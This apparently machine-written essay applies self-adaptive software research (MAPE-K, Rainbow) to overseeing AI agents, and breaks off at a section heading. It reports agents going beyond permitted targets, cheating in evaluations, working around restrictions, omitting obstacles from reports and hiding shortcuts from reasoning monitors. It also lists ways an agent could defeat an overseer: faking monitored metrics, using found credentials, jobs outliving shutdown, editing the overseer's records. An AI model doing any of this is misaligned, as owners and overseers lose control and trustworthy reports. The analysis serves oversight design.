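# What research on self-adaptive software offers the oversight of AI agents

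## Self-adaptive systems and AI agents

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs, so that it keeps meeting its goals as conditions change. For example, a web shop might automatically rent extra servers during a sale and release them afterwards. Engineers choose this design when they cannot predict conditions such as how many people will use the software, which outside services will fail, or what those services will cost. Human operators can monitor and respond to such changes, but the work is expensive and prone to error, and much software has to run day and night. In a self-adaptive system, a second program supervises the main one and does most of this work.

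Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a self-adaptive system. Weyns (2020), in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, defines one by two principles. Under the external principle, an observer sees the system handle changes in its surroundings, itself and its goals with little or no human help. Under the internal principle, engineers build the system in two parts, one that serves the users and a separate feedback loop that monitors and adjusts the first. The internal principle is stricter. A swarm of robots in which each robot follows simple local rules may adapt very well, but it does not meet Weyns's definition because no distinct part of it handles adaptation.

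### The parts of a self-adaptive system

A self-adaptive system has a managed system, which does the work users want, and a managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. An adaptation goal is a property that the managing system must maintain, such as a limit on response time, cost or failures. The environment is the users, networks and outside services that the software interacts with.

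Weyns illustrates these terms with a remote health service. Software takes patients' measurements, passes them to a medical service for analysis and, depending on the result, orders a change of medication or raises an alarm. That workflow is the managed system. Several outside companies offer each service, at different prices and with different failure rates. These companies and the patients are part of the environment. The adaptation goals are to keep failures below a threshold (one exercise in the book allows 10% over 100 calls) and to minimize cost. The managing system tracks failures and prices, and switches suppliers when necessary to meet these goals.

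The boundary between a self-adaptive system and its environment depends on what the system can control. Weyns (2017), in *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems*, gives the example of a robot that uses a camera its managing system cannot adjust. The camera then counts as part of the environment, no matter how much the robot depends on it.

People write the adaptation goals and can make mistakes in them. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, expected automation to reduce human error overall, but also to "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make" in specifying goals. They added that such mistakes would be hard to trace, because a goal affects the system's behaviour only indirectly.

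### One cycle on a pool of web servers

The standard feedback loop, MAPE-K, has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. Kephart and Chess described it in 2003, and it is still the field's reference design.

Znn.com, an imaginary news site that Cheng and Schmerl describe as a test case for researchers, shows what the loop is for. A pool of servers answers readers' requests. Readers want their pages quickly, and the owner wants to keep the server bill within a budget. Big news brings a surge of readers, which makes it hard to do both. On the morning of 17 August 2006, after a break in a well-known murder case, the real news site rockymountainnews.com took more than two minutes to deliver an almost blank page. Administrators usually dealt with such surges by hand. At Znn.com they can add a server, remove one, switch the site to plain text, or switch it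 back to multimedia.

A managing system can take the same steps. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar case in *SWIM*, a simulated web application by Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan. Average response time must not exceed 750 milliseconds, but a surge has raised it to 900.

The loop begins with monitoring. *Rainbow* (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) presents a framework that serves as a reusable version of the loop. Small programs measure response times, server load and connection bandwidth, and their readings update a model of the system. The model is a graph of clients and server groups, with the measured values attached to each.

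Analysis compares the model with the adaptation goal. Since 900 is more than 750, the loop has to act, and the right action depends on why the pages are slow. Garlan and colleagues had already used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out the possible causes, which are too much load on the servers and too little bandwidth between servers and client. Their program checks the load first and adds a server if the load is above its limit. It then checks the bandwidth and moves the client to another group of servers if the connection is too slow. Suppose the load is too high here.

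Planning involves choosing between plain text, which saves the cost of another server but gives readers less, and an extra server, which keeps the pictures but adds to the bill. Rainbow's solution for Znn.com uses utility theory to score each combination of speed, cost and content by how much the owner values it, then takes the option with the best expected score. Pandey and colleagues use both options in turn. A fixed rule first lowers content quality to 70% to bring response times back under control quickly. A language model then looks up the record of the surge, confirms that high load caused it and proposes another server. It tests the proposal on a predictive model of the server pool, which predicts a response time safely below 750 milliseconds even with full content restored. A separate checker compares the plan with hard limits, such as a maximum of three servers.

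Execution turns the plan into commands that start the machine and connect it to the pool. A change in the middle of a request can leave the software in an inconsistent state. According to Weyns, the classic remedy is to wait until the part to be changed is quiescent, meaning that it has no activity in progress. The loop then records what it did and what followed, so that the next analysis can use the record as well as new measurements.

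This cycle is reactive because it starts only after a breach. A proactive loop forecasts the surge and adds the server early. Either kind may fail to find a configuration that meets the goals in time, in which case the managing system can switch to a reduced but safe mode or ask a person to decide.

### From operators' chores to uncertainty

Academic work on software that adapts itself goes back at least to 1998, but IBM gave it much of its momentum. Paul Horn, the company's senior vice president of research, presented autonomic computing in a keynote in March 2001, and in October IBM released a manifesto that called software complexity the main obstacle to further progress in the industry. The term alludes to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess, two IBM researchers, set out the research programme in 2003.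 They started from the burden on administrators, noting that merging two systems could occupy teams of expert programmers for months. Weyns's 2017 history sorts the work that followed into six waves. The first automates operators' tasks, and by the fifth the central problem is uncertainty, meaning that a system and its operating conditions are not fully known before it goes into service. Industry has only partly made this shift. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, collected 184 responses from practitioners across 21 countries. An earlier analysis of the first batch, *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), found that industry focuses on automatic scaling, reconfiguration and tuning, and gives uncertainty less attention than academics do.

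### An AI agent in charge of the pool

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out sequences of actions through software tools. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes the mechanism as a cycle: the model thinks, calls a tool, reads the result and decides again, until a stopping condition holds. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also lists multi-step planning and lasting memory as typical features. The agent's cycle resembles MAPE-K, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* places it in the same lineage. Despite this resemblance, the agent's cycle serves the user's task and does not supervise the agent.

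Research on self-adaptation has mostly used language models as the supervisor rather than the system being supervised. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, survey their use in reading logs, forecasting, drawing up plans and explaining decisions to people. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), which reuses Kephart and Chess's title, tested a team of language-model agents on Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop built from many small services. *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents* (2025) points out that such agents do not know in advance how a particular service arranges its monitoring. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (2025) criticises an earlier system for executing a language model's decisions without human oversight, an objection that concerns the agent more than the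 servers.

Suppose an AI agent maintains the server pool. It reads logs, edits configuration files, restarts machines and buys new ones with the owner's money. The managing system, here called the overseer, supervises the agent. Oversight means observing the agent, judging its actions, and restricting, correcting and stopping it.

When response time reaches 900 milliseconds, the agent might read the logs, rent two more servers and rewrite the rule that distributes requests among the servers. The overseer observes by recording the agent's commands and the bill. It judges whether the rentals fit the budget and whether the new rule affects anything outside the server pool. It can restrict the agent by refusing a third rental, correct it by having it restore the old rule, or stop it by withdrawing its access and calling an operator.

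| | Server pool | Server pool with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Managed system | The servers and the software that distributes requests | The AI agent |
| Managing system | A feedback loop | The overseer |
| Environment | Readers and networks | The servers, readers, networks and suppliers of machines |
| Adaptation goals | Response time below 750 milliseconds; cost within budget | Spending below a cap; no changes outside the pool; a complete log |
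| Interventions | Add or remove a server; change the type of content | Refuse a command; order a change undone; narrow permissions; stop the agent |

The servers are now part of the environment rather than the managed system, because the overseer acts on the agent and only the agent acts on the servers. In relation to the servers, the agent is itself a managing system. Weyns's model allows such stacks, in which each layer manages the one beneath it.

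Some engineers already design overseers along these lines. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) puts a MAPE-K-style loop around AI agents that act in the physical world. One module watches execution, another checks it against policy, and a third plans and carries out recovery after a violation. A gate also blocks forbidden actions before they occur. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they work, because an early decision in a long task can affect everything after it. Many of the worst problems therefore arise during execution, after any fixed scripts were written and before anyone reviews the logs. In *Exo* (2026), however, the supervisor is not separate from the agent, which inspects and rewrites its own harness (the software around the model) during its ordinary work.

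There are good grounds for borrowing from research on self-adaptive software, which grew out of the same difficulty, that the knowledge needed for a decision often arrives only once the software is running. Its supervisors also work from outside the software. Garlan and colleagues pointed out that developers can add external control even to old software whose source code they cannot obtain. Anyone who supervises a language model is in a comparable position, since its inner workings are hard to read. However, Weyns notes that ten years passed before the first empirical evidence appeared for Garlan and colleagues' claim that external control is the more effective engineering solution.

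Other features of the server pool carry over less easily to agents. The managing system at Znn.com chooses among four moves, whereas an agent with command-line access can combine actions that nobody listed. Response time is a single number with a limit, but whether an agent has made a sound repair is often a matter of judgement. Rainbow could trace slow pages to their cause because its developers had already narrowed the candidates to two measurable properties. The possible causes of a language model's mistakes cannot be narrowed to such a short list. Unlike an agent, a server has no goals of its own and does not behave differently when it is monitored. These measurements do not capture that difference, but it largely determines which ideas for supervising servers still work for agents.

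## Components that have goals or react to supervision

Observers can test whether a component pursues goals or reacts to supervision without deciding whether a language model has beliefs or desires, if they define these kinds of component by behaviour alone.

A component is passive if its behaviour depends only on its inputs and settings. It is goal-pursuing if it keeps working toward a goal when something blocks one way of reaching it. It is strategic if its behaviour depends on what it expects its supervisor to see or do.

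Taken literally, the definition of a passive component covers every computer program, including a language model, whose output depends only on its inputs, its settings and chance. The label is useful only where engineers can list the inputs that matter and predict the component's response from them, as they can fairly well for a server pool.

The test for goal pursuit is to block the component's usual route and see whether it finds another. The test for strategic behavior is to change the information the component receives about its supervision, while keeping the task and the actual supervision the same, and see whether its behavior changes. A component may respond differently in different jobs, so each label applies to a component in a particular setting. A component can be both goal-pursuing and strategic.

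### The stable-response assumption

A supervision policy covers what a supervisor records, checks, blocks and corrects. A supervisor usually chooses a new policy based on how a component behaved under an earlier one. This relies on the stable-response assumption that behaviour observed under one policy will persist when the policy changes. If P(b | x, π) is the probability that the component attempts behaviour b in situation x under policy π, the assumption is that P(b | x, π) = P(b | x, π′) when the policy changes from π to π′.

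Suppose that an overseer checks every command from the agent that maintains the server pool, and finds that 10 in every 1,000 break a rule. To save money, it starts checking a random tenth of them. If the agent behaves the same under fewer checks, the overseer will miss about 9 of the 10 violations in every 1,000 commands. If the agent breaks rules more often when it expects fewer checks, say 50 times in 1,000, the overseer will miss about 45. But it will also find about 5 violations in the 100 commands it checks, instead of 1, which will warn it that something has changed. An agent that can tell which commands the overseer will check is a harder problem, because it could break rules only in the others, and the overseer would find no violations in its sample.

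The assumption usually holds for a passive component, apart from side effects such as monitoring software slowing a server down. For a component that pursues a goal, it holds when the supervisor changes only its own monitoring. It fails when the supervisor blocks one route to the goal, because the component then tries other routes, about which the supervisor may have no data. A strategic component can change its behavior in response to a change in monitoring, or even to an announcement of one.

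### Goals, conflicts and models of the supervisor

Having a goal, having a goal that conflicts with the supervisor's, and acting on a model of the supervisor are three different things. An agent that tries a second download site when the first is down has a goal, which its supervisor probably shares. An agent that keeps renting servers to speed up a website conflicts with a supervisor that has to limit spending, even if the agent has no information about the supervisor. An agent that writes a fuller log because it expects an engineer to read it is acting on a model of its supervisor, but their goals don't conflict.

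The remedy for a conflict depends on whether the components' goals differ and whether they model each other. Better information or a restated goal may settle a conflict between components that do not model each other. A cooperative agent with a good model of its supervisor is often easier to work with, since it can ask before doing something the supervisor would refuse. If an agent with such a model has a conflicting goal, the same information may help it avoid detection.

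### From a thermostat to competing managers

A thermostat might switch a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its behaviour depends on one input and two settings, though people often describe it as trying to keep the room warm. It is passive because, if the heater breaks, it keeps sending the same signal and does not switch to another source of heat. A building controller that starts a second boiler when the first fails is goal-pursuing, even though engineers listed both options in advance. The managing system at Znn.com is goal-pursuing in the same limited way, since it can switch to plain text when it has no spare servers. Goal pursuit therefore comes in degrees, and a supervisor needs to know how many ways a component can find to reach its goal and whether anyone listed them beforehand.

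Even very simple components can work against each other. Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, connected two IBM products to the same web server. A performance manager controlled how many requests the server handled at once, aiming for 90% processor use. A power manager kept electricity consumption under a cap by slowing the processor. Demand was steady and the cap was fixed at 100 watts, so the researchers expected the performance manager to settle easily, but processor use, clock speed and other measurements swung widely throughout the experiment.

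The performance manager had the wrong figure for the processor's speed. It estimated the work in each request from a simple balance:

processor utilization × clock speed = cycles per request × concurrent requests × throughput per concurrent request

The performance manager calculated the work per request as if the clock speed were 3,000 MHz, but the power manager generally kept the speed below that. At 2,000 MHz, for example, this overestimates the work by half. Because its estimates were too high, the performance manager admitted fewer requests. The server then drew less power, so the power manager raised the clock speed. That lowered the estimates, so the performance manager admitted more requests, and the cycle began again.

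The swings stopped when the researchers gave the performance manager the actual clock speed. They also wrote a joint utility function, which subtracts a penalty for power use from a score for response time, and used it to set the power cap as demand varied. Average power consumption fell from 104.9 watts to between 92.7 and 96.1, depending on the policy. The policy that used the least power also missed the response-time target more often.

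Each manager in this experiment had one control and no way to find another, so both were more like the thermostat than an AI agent. Neither had a model of the other. Their aims still conflicted, and the stable-response assumption still failed, because the performance manager's behaviour at full clock speed did not reliably predict its behaviour under the power cap. One extra number was enough to stabilize the system, partly because neither manager could use the information to evade the other.

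Such a repair also requires access to both products. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* that designers often cannot see inside all the modules they need to coordinate, and that uncoordinated power controls can be unsafe as well as wasteful.

### Earlier work on components with their own objectives

Research on self-adaptive software has considered components with objectives of their own. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess imagined large systems built from "autonomic elements", each made up of a manager and one or more resources it manages. An element would refuse a request that did not fit its own goals. Elements would negotiate with one another, monitor their suppliers and customers, and respond to a broken agreement by imposing a penalty, renegotiating or ending the relationship.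 An element with an unreliable supplier might find a new one without diagnosing the fault, which is goal pursuit in the sense used here. White, Hanson and colleagues also gave negotiation a prominent place in the architecture they described in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* and partly validated in two prototypes.

Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, distinguish three ways for people to instruct software components. An action policy specifies what to do in a given situation. A goal policy specifies an acceptable result and leaves the system to find the actions. A utility function scores every possible state, so the system looks for the best feasible state rather than the first acceptable one. In their prototype data centre, each application has a manager that calculates the value to that application of each possible number of servers.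 A central arbiter, with no information about how the applications work, allocates the servers to maximize the total reported value.

The arbiter depends on accurate reports. Suppose it has three servers to divide between two applications. The first application's manager reports values of 10, 16 and 18 for one, two and three servers, and the second's reports 9, 14 and 15. The best division gives two servers to the first application and one to the second, for a total value of 25. If the second manager doubles all its figures, the arbiter gives its application two servers instead of one, and the true total falls to 24. A manager that inflated its figures because it expected this response would be strategic. A later section covers game models, which deal with such incentives directly.

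Kephart and Chess also saw that learning becomes harder when many elements learn at once. Each element changes the conditions that the others are learning about, even if nothing outside the system changes, and their behaviour may never stabilise. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, added that many optimization methods assume a fixed objective and never recheck it. Researchers had already seen this assumption produce pathological behaviour in systems with several adapting agents. This is close to a failure of the stable-response assumption, but these elements adapt to the effects of one another's actions and need no expectations about a supervisor to do so.

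Kephart and Chess warned that attackers could gain great leverage by altering a system's high-level policies, and called for research into preventing "the fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements". However, they did not discuss an element that performs well only while its supervisor is watching. Kephart expected elements to interact in a "largely cooperative" way until systems extended beyond single organizations, when economic incentives would become important. An AI agent, by contrast, may work against its overseer even when the same company runs both.

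### Independently owned systems

Different owners may run the parts of a larger system, as with networked smart homes. In *On the Challenges of Self-Adaptation in Systems of Systems*, Weyns and Andersson (2013) follow earlier work by Maier in requiring that each part of such a system be able to operate usefully on its own and continue to exist independently after joining the whole. No single supervisor in these systems has the knowledge and authority to adapt every part. Designers need enough control to integrate the system, but they will fail if they try to control more than their authority allows.

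Weyns and Andersson describe three ways to arrange the feedback loops. The loops can act separately, which gives each system's designer the most freedom but allows side effects. In one project, smart homes for elderly people activate services as circumstances change, which may force care workers' mobile devices to reschedule a series of visits. Loops can also share information but make their own decisions, as when traffic cameras check whether neighbouring cameras still work and regroup after a failure. Or they can decide together, which gives designers the most help in meeting goals for the whole system but makes the parts more dependent on one another.

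A component with an independent owner does not necessarily pursue goals or act strategically. A traffic camera that belongs to another city may be completely passive, although its owner would be acting strategically if it reported the camera as broken to avoid an inspection. The examples give little evidence about such cases. Weyns and Andersson acknowledge that none of the examples fully meets Maier's requirements, and the cameras and care devices have no apparent reason to mislead one another.

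An overseer of AI agents normally has the authority that the supervisor of a system of systems lacks, because it can refuse commands and withdraw access. But it may not know enough to use that authority well.

### An AI agent that meets a blocked route

Suppose the overseer of the server pool refuses to let the agent rent a third server. The agent might repeat the request a few times and then report failure, as a passive script would. It might pursue its goal as the owner wants, by reducing picture quality, which is a permitted way to speed up the site. It might also pursue the goal beyond its authority, by charging the server to another team's budget. It can do any of this without considering the overseer. The agent is strategic if it sends a fuller explanation because it expects this to win approval, or if it waits to buy the server until it expects no one to check.

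Owners use agents largely because agents can find another way to reach a goal when the first one fails. An overseer therefore cannot treat goal pursuit itself as a fault, and has to distinguish permitted ways of reaching the goal from forbidden ones.

OpenAI designed an evaluation of this situation after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result is consistent with a component that pursues goals. Astra could still be pursuing a goal too, since a model can respect the limit and try every permitted route. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not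 establish that a model is reliable across settings.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken similar unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which almost exactly matches this report's definition of a goal-pursuing component. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The finding is weaker evidence of strategic conduct, because an agent can work around a restriction without any expectation about who is watching.

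### Rates of cheating

Two organizations have published rates of cheating across several models. Gray Swan, a security startup, tests agents in 25 scenarios and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is outside the task's scope or explicitly against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model.

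| Tests | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AISI | Claude 4.7 Opus | 9.1% |

Gray Swan rates cannot be compared with AISI rates because the tasks differ. With 475 runs each, chance could easily account for the small difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it is less likely to explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

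These results support the claim that models pursue goals past a limit, though how often they do so varies widely between models. The results do not measure how persistently a model pursues a goal within its limits. A model that rarely cheats may be just as good at finding permitted alternatives as one that cheats half the time. The results also do not show whether a model cheats more when it expects less supervision.

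### Signs of strategic conduct

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) has more direct evidence on supervision. According to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already coined the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model considers, in its written reasoning, how it will be graded or rewarded.

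A strategic component needs some way to recognize supervision, and these findings suggest that the model has one. They do not establish that the model behaves differently in ordinary work when it expects a check, because a model can recognize a test without changing its behaviour, and can be capable of evading a monitor without usually doing so. Still, the findings weaken the case for assuming that good behaviour in an evaluation will continue afterwards.

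OpenAI (November 2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. That improvement makes the omissions look more like a poor reporting habit than concealment, though a strategic model might also report more fully if the instructions led it to expect closer checking.

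*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. In 5 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These are the closest to strategic conduct, since such steps are useful mainly when someone might look more closely. However, no agent in the collection took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

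### Goals, habits or badly specified tasks

People disagree about whether such conduct shows that AI agents have goals. A model might instead be repeating habits it learned in training, or doing what a badly specified task appeared to require. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Clearer instructions should correct a misunderstanding, and blocking a particular shortcut or retraining the model not to take it should deal with a narrow habit. But an agent with a more general tendency to reach the goal may find another shortcut when the first is blocked.

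One set of incidents is good evidence for the badly specified task. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Models then attacked real outside systems, and one attacked a company's website in four runs. All the incidents occurred in one outside partner's evaluations, which also suggests a fault in the set-up.

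That fault does not fully explain the incidents. In its own assessment, Anthropic describes altering one transcript to give the model stronger signs that its surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it recognized that real harm had become more likely. But the models never departed from the exercises they were trying to solve, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. They did not hide evidence or try to coordinate with other agents. This conduct fits the pursuit of an assigned goal much better than an independent aim or a strategy against the evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar pattern in other recent evaluations, where models used configuration errors but did not break through the barriers of the company's own test environment to reach outside resources.

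CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that they suspect the cheating comes from the techniques developers use in training and alignment. The fall from 48% to zero between two OpenAI models also fits the view that training largely determines this conduct. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, less than half acknowledged that it was wrong.

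Training can produce either a fixed habit of trying one shortcut or a general tendency to finish tasks by whatever means work, so a supervisor cannot tell how flexible a tendency is just from knowing that it came from training. The general tendency is goal pursuit by the behavioural definition, whatever its origin.

Some conduct is hard to explain as excessive persistence with an assigned task. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes cases in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The case studies include altered records and a hidden code change. These cases are the clearest evidence in this section of a goal that conflicts with the supervisor's, and the concealment suggests that the model had some expectation of what the supervisor would see. They do not show how common such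 conduct is in ordinary work. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in earlier tests of this kind, such as blackmail scenarios.

Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. To test for a misunderstanding, researchers can state the limit explicitly and make clear that the systems are real. If the conduct stops, the original task was probably badly specified. To tell a habit from a goal, they can remove the familiar shortcut and leave an unfamiliar one available. An agent with only a habit should try the old shortcut and fail, while an agent pursuing a goal should search for the new one. Researchers can also leave the old shortcut in place but make it useless for the task, in which case an agent that keeps taking it is probably acting from habit.

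Testing for strategic behavior requires two groups of runs that are identical except that researchers tell the agent in one group that a reviewer will read its log, and in the other that no one will. They record everything in both groups. A consistent difference in behavior would be evidence that the agent responds to expected supervision. The comparison fails if the agent does not believe what it is told or recognizes both conditions as a test. The agent's written reasoning can help to interpret the result, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) found that a model can stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer.

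Studying rare misconduct also requires many runs. Researchers would need about 2,900 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.8% to 1.6% at the conventional 5% significance level. That is six times as many as AISI ran for each model. Ordinary work provides far more runs and fewer signs that the agent is being tested, but the tasks vary much more and any misconduct can do real damage.

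## Keeping the overseer separate from the agent

Engineers of self-adaptive software usually put the adaptation logic in a separate program, mainly because this makes the software easier to build and maintain. The alternative is to put it inside the application, like code that retries a failed request or gives up after a timeout. Garlan and colleagues argued in 2004 that such code handles problems in the wider system badly. A client that waits too long for a page can detect the delay, but it cannot determine whether the servers are overloaded or the connection is slow. Such code is also hard to change or reuse in other applications. A separate managing system can combine readings from the whole system, and engineers can analyse, revise and reuse it without changing the application.

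None of these reasons depends on the risk that the managed system might interfere with its supervisor. Research on multi-agent systems includes a similar design that does address this risk. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* cites Law-Governed Interaction, in which an external mechanism enforces the rules so that nobody has to rely on each agent to comply. Both reasons for separation apply to AI agents, because a spending rule is easier to revise in a separate program than by retraining a model, and the agent should not be able to waive the rule. But preventing the agent from waiving the rule requires a much stricter separation. For maintenance alone, both programs can run on one machine under the same account.

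### External, layered and decentralised designs

Rainbow, the framework by Garlan and colleagues, separates the application from the whole feedback loop with a single boundary. The loop is reusable, so engineers who want to supervise a new application only have to describe its parts, limits and possible repairs. Only measurements and changes cross the boundary, which leaves few points of contact to protect, although Rainbow was not designed for that purpose.

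Kramer and Magee (2007), in *Self-Managed Systems*, adapt a three-layer design from robotics so that slow planning does not hold up fast responses. The bottom layer contains the working components and makes quick local adjustments. When it reports a situation it cannot handle, the middle layer looks for a stored plan that fits and carries it out. The top layer produces new plans when the middle layer has none or when people change the goals. In the server pool, the bottom layer might shift requests between servers every second, and the middle layer might follow a stored plan for adding a server. The top layer might take several minutes to work out a new plan after a supplier goes out of business.

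When an AI agent is in the bottom layer, the weak point is its reporting to the layers above. An agent that cannot finish a task within its limits should report this, and the upper layers may do nothing until it does. If the agent finds its own way past a limit, it has no failure to report, so the upper layers may not step in.

In a decentralised design, several managing systems each observe and control part of the whole. *On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2013) classifies these designs by how they distribute the steps of MAPE-K. In one pattern, each machine does its own monitoring and execution while a central program analyses and plans. In another, each region has its own planner, and the planners coordinate changes that affect more than one region. Decentralised designs can grow more easily than a single loop, and some can keep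 working after losing a managing system.

Local loops have two drawbacks for oversight. A local loop often runs on the machine it manages, where an agent with administrator rights could switch it off. Separate overseers may also each approve part of a plan that neither would approve as a whole. Suppose the owner wants an agent to spend no more than €600 a day, and the overseers of two server pools each allow it €500. The agent can then spend €1,000 a day without exceeding either overseer's limit. The overseers could prevent this by sharing their spending records.

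### Four premises of separation

All three designs work as intended only if four premises hold:

- **Sensors:** the component does not write the measurements that the supervisor relies on.
- **Controls:** when the supervisor restricts, changes or stops the component, this takes effect.
- **Knowledge:** the component cannot alter the supervisor's models, rules, goals or records.
- **Decision logic:** the supervisor does not rely on the component's own judgement to decide.

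A pool of ordinary servers satisfies these premises fairly well without special precautions. A faulty server may send a wrong reading or fail to shut down, but it does not look for ways around the managing system. An AI agent might, so each premise needs checking.

### Sensors that the agent can influence

The agent can influence some of the information available to the server pool's overseer more than the rest. The supplier of the machines issues the bill, so the agent cannot write it. A gateway's record of the commands sent to the servers is also good evidence, although if the agent runs a script, the record may show only the script's name. Logs on the servers are weaker evidence because the agent can edit files there. The agent writes its own progress reports and reasoning. It could even influence the measured response time, by discovering which page the monitoring program requests and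 speeding up only that page.

The agent's written reasoning may reveal a problem before any command does, but training can make it a less reliable sensor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

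According to the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start of training (about 11 silent and 89 openly discussed) would become 126 by the end (about 46 silent and 80 openly discussed). An overseer that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would find a fall of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words would find a fall of 61%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

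The fall in mentions of hacking was a training effect and does not by itself show that the model was acting strategically. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts makes mentions rarer whether or not the model expects anyone to read its reasoning. In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

The result still matters for the sensor premise because the sensor became less reliable without anyone tampering with it, simply because training acted on what it measured. Servers do not learn to produce better readings when a managing system acts on their response times. An overseer can read a language model's reasoning and act on what it finds, but developers who train against the same text risk losing that information. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes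 in its reasoning.

Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. An overseer may therefore rely on a model's reasoning before anyone has tested how well the model can control it.

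### Controls and knowledge within the agent's reach

An overseer's refusal stops an action only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. Suppose the overseer runs a gateway through which the agent rents machines. If the agent finds the supplier's password in a configuration file, it can rent a machine directly, and the gateway never receives a request to refuse. An order to stop can also fail, because a job the agent scheduled for the night, perhaps for a good reason, may still run after the overseer withdraws the agent's access.

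Owners can reduce these risks with ordinary security measures, such as keeping the supplier's password off any machine the agent can read and cancelling the agent's scheduled jobs when they stop it. An agent pursuing a goal may find an unused second route to the supplier on the first day that the gateway refuses a request, whereas in a pool of ordinary servers that route could stay open for years without causing trouble. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had a habit of working around restrictions on real websites, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

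The overseer's knowledge includes the spending cap, the list of permitted commands and the history of the agent's actions. If the overseer keeps these in files on a machine that the agent administers, the agent can change them, possibly by accident. An agent that deletes old logs to free disk space might delete the overseer's history with them. Storing the files on a separate machine under a separate account would prevent this.

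Indirect influence is harder to prevent, because many managing systems update their knowledge from experience. An overseer that learns normal spending from the agent's past bills may accept a slow rise that it would reject if it happened all at once. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* suggests refining rules using audit records and relaxing them gradually as confidence grows. This relies on the stable-response assumption, since a strategic agent could behave well until the rules were loose enough to exploit.

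Exo, the system whose agent rewrites its own harness, is deliberately built without much of this separation. That makes the agent more adaptable, but the owner has to keep any rule they want to be sure of where the agent cannot rewrite it.

### A language model inside the loop or in place of it

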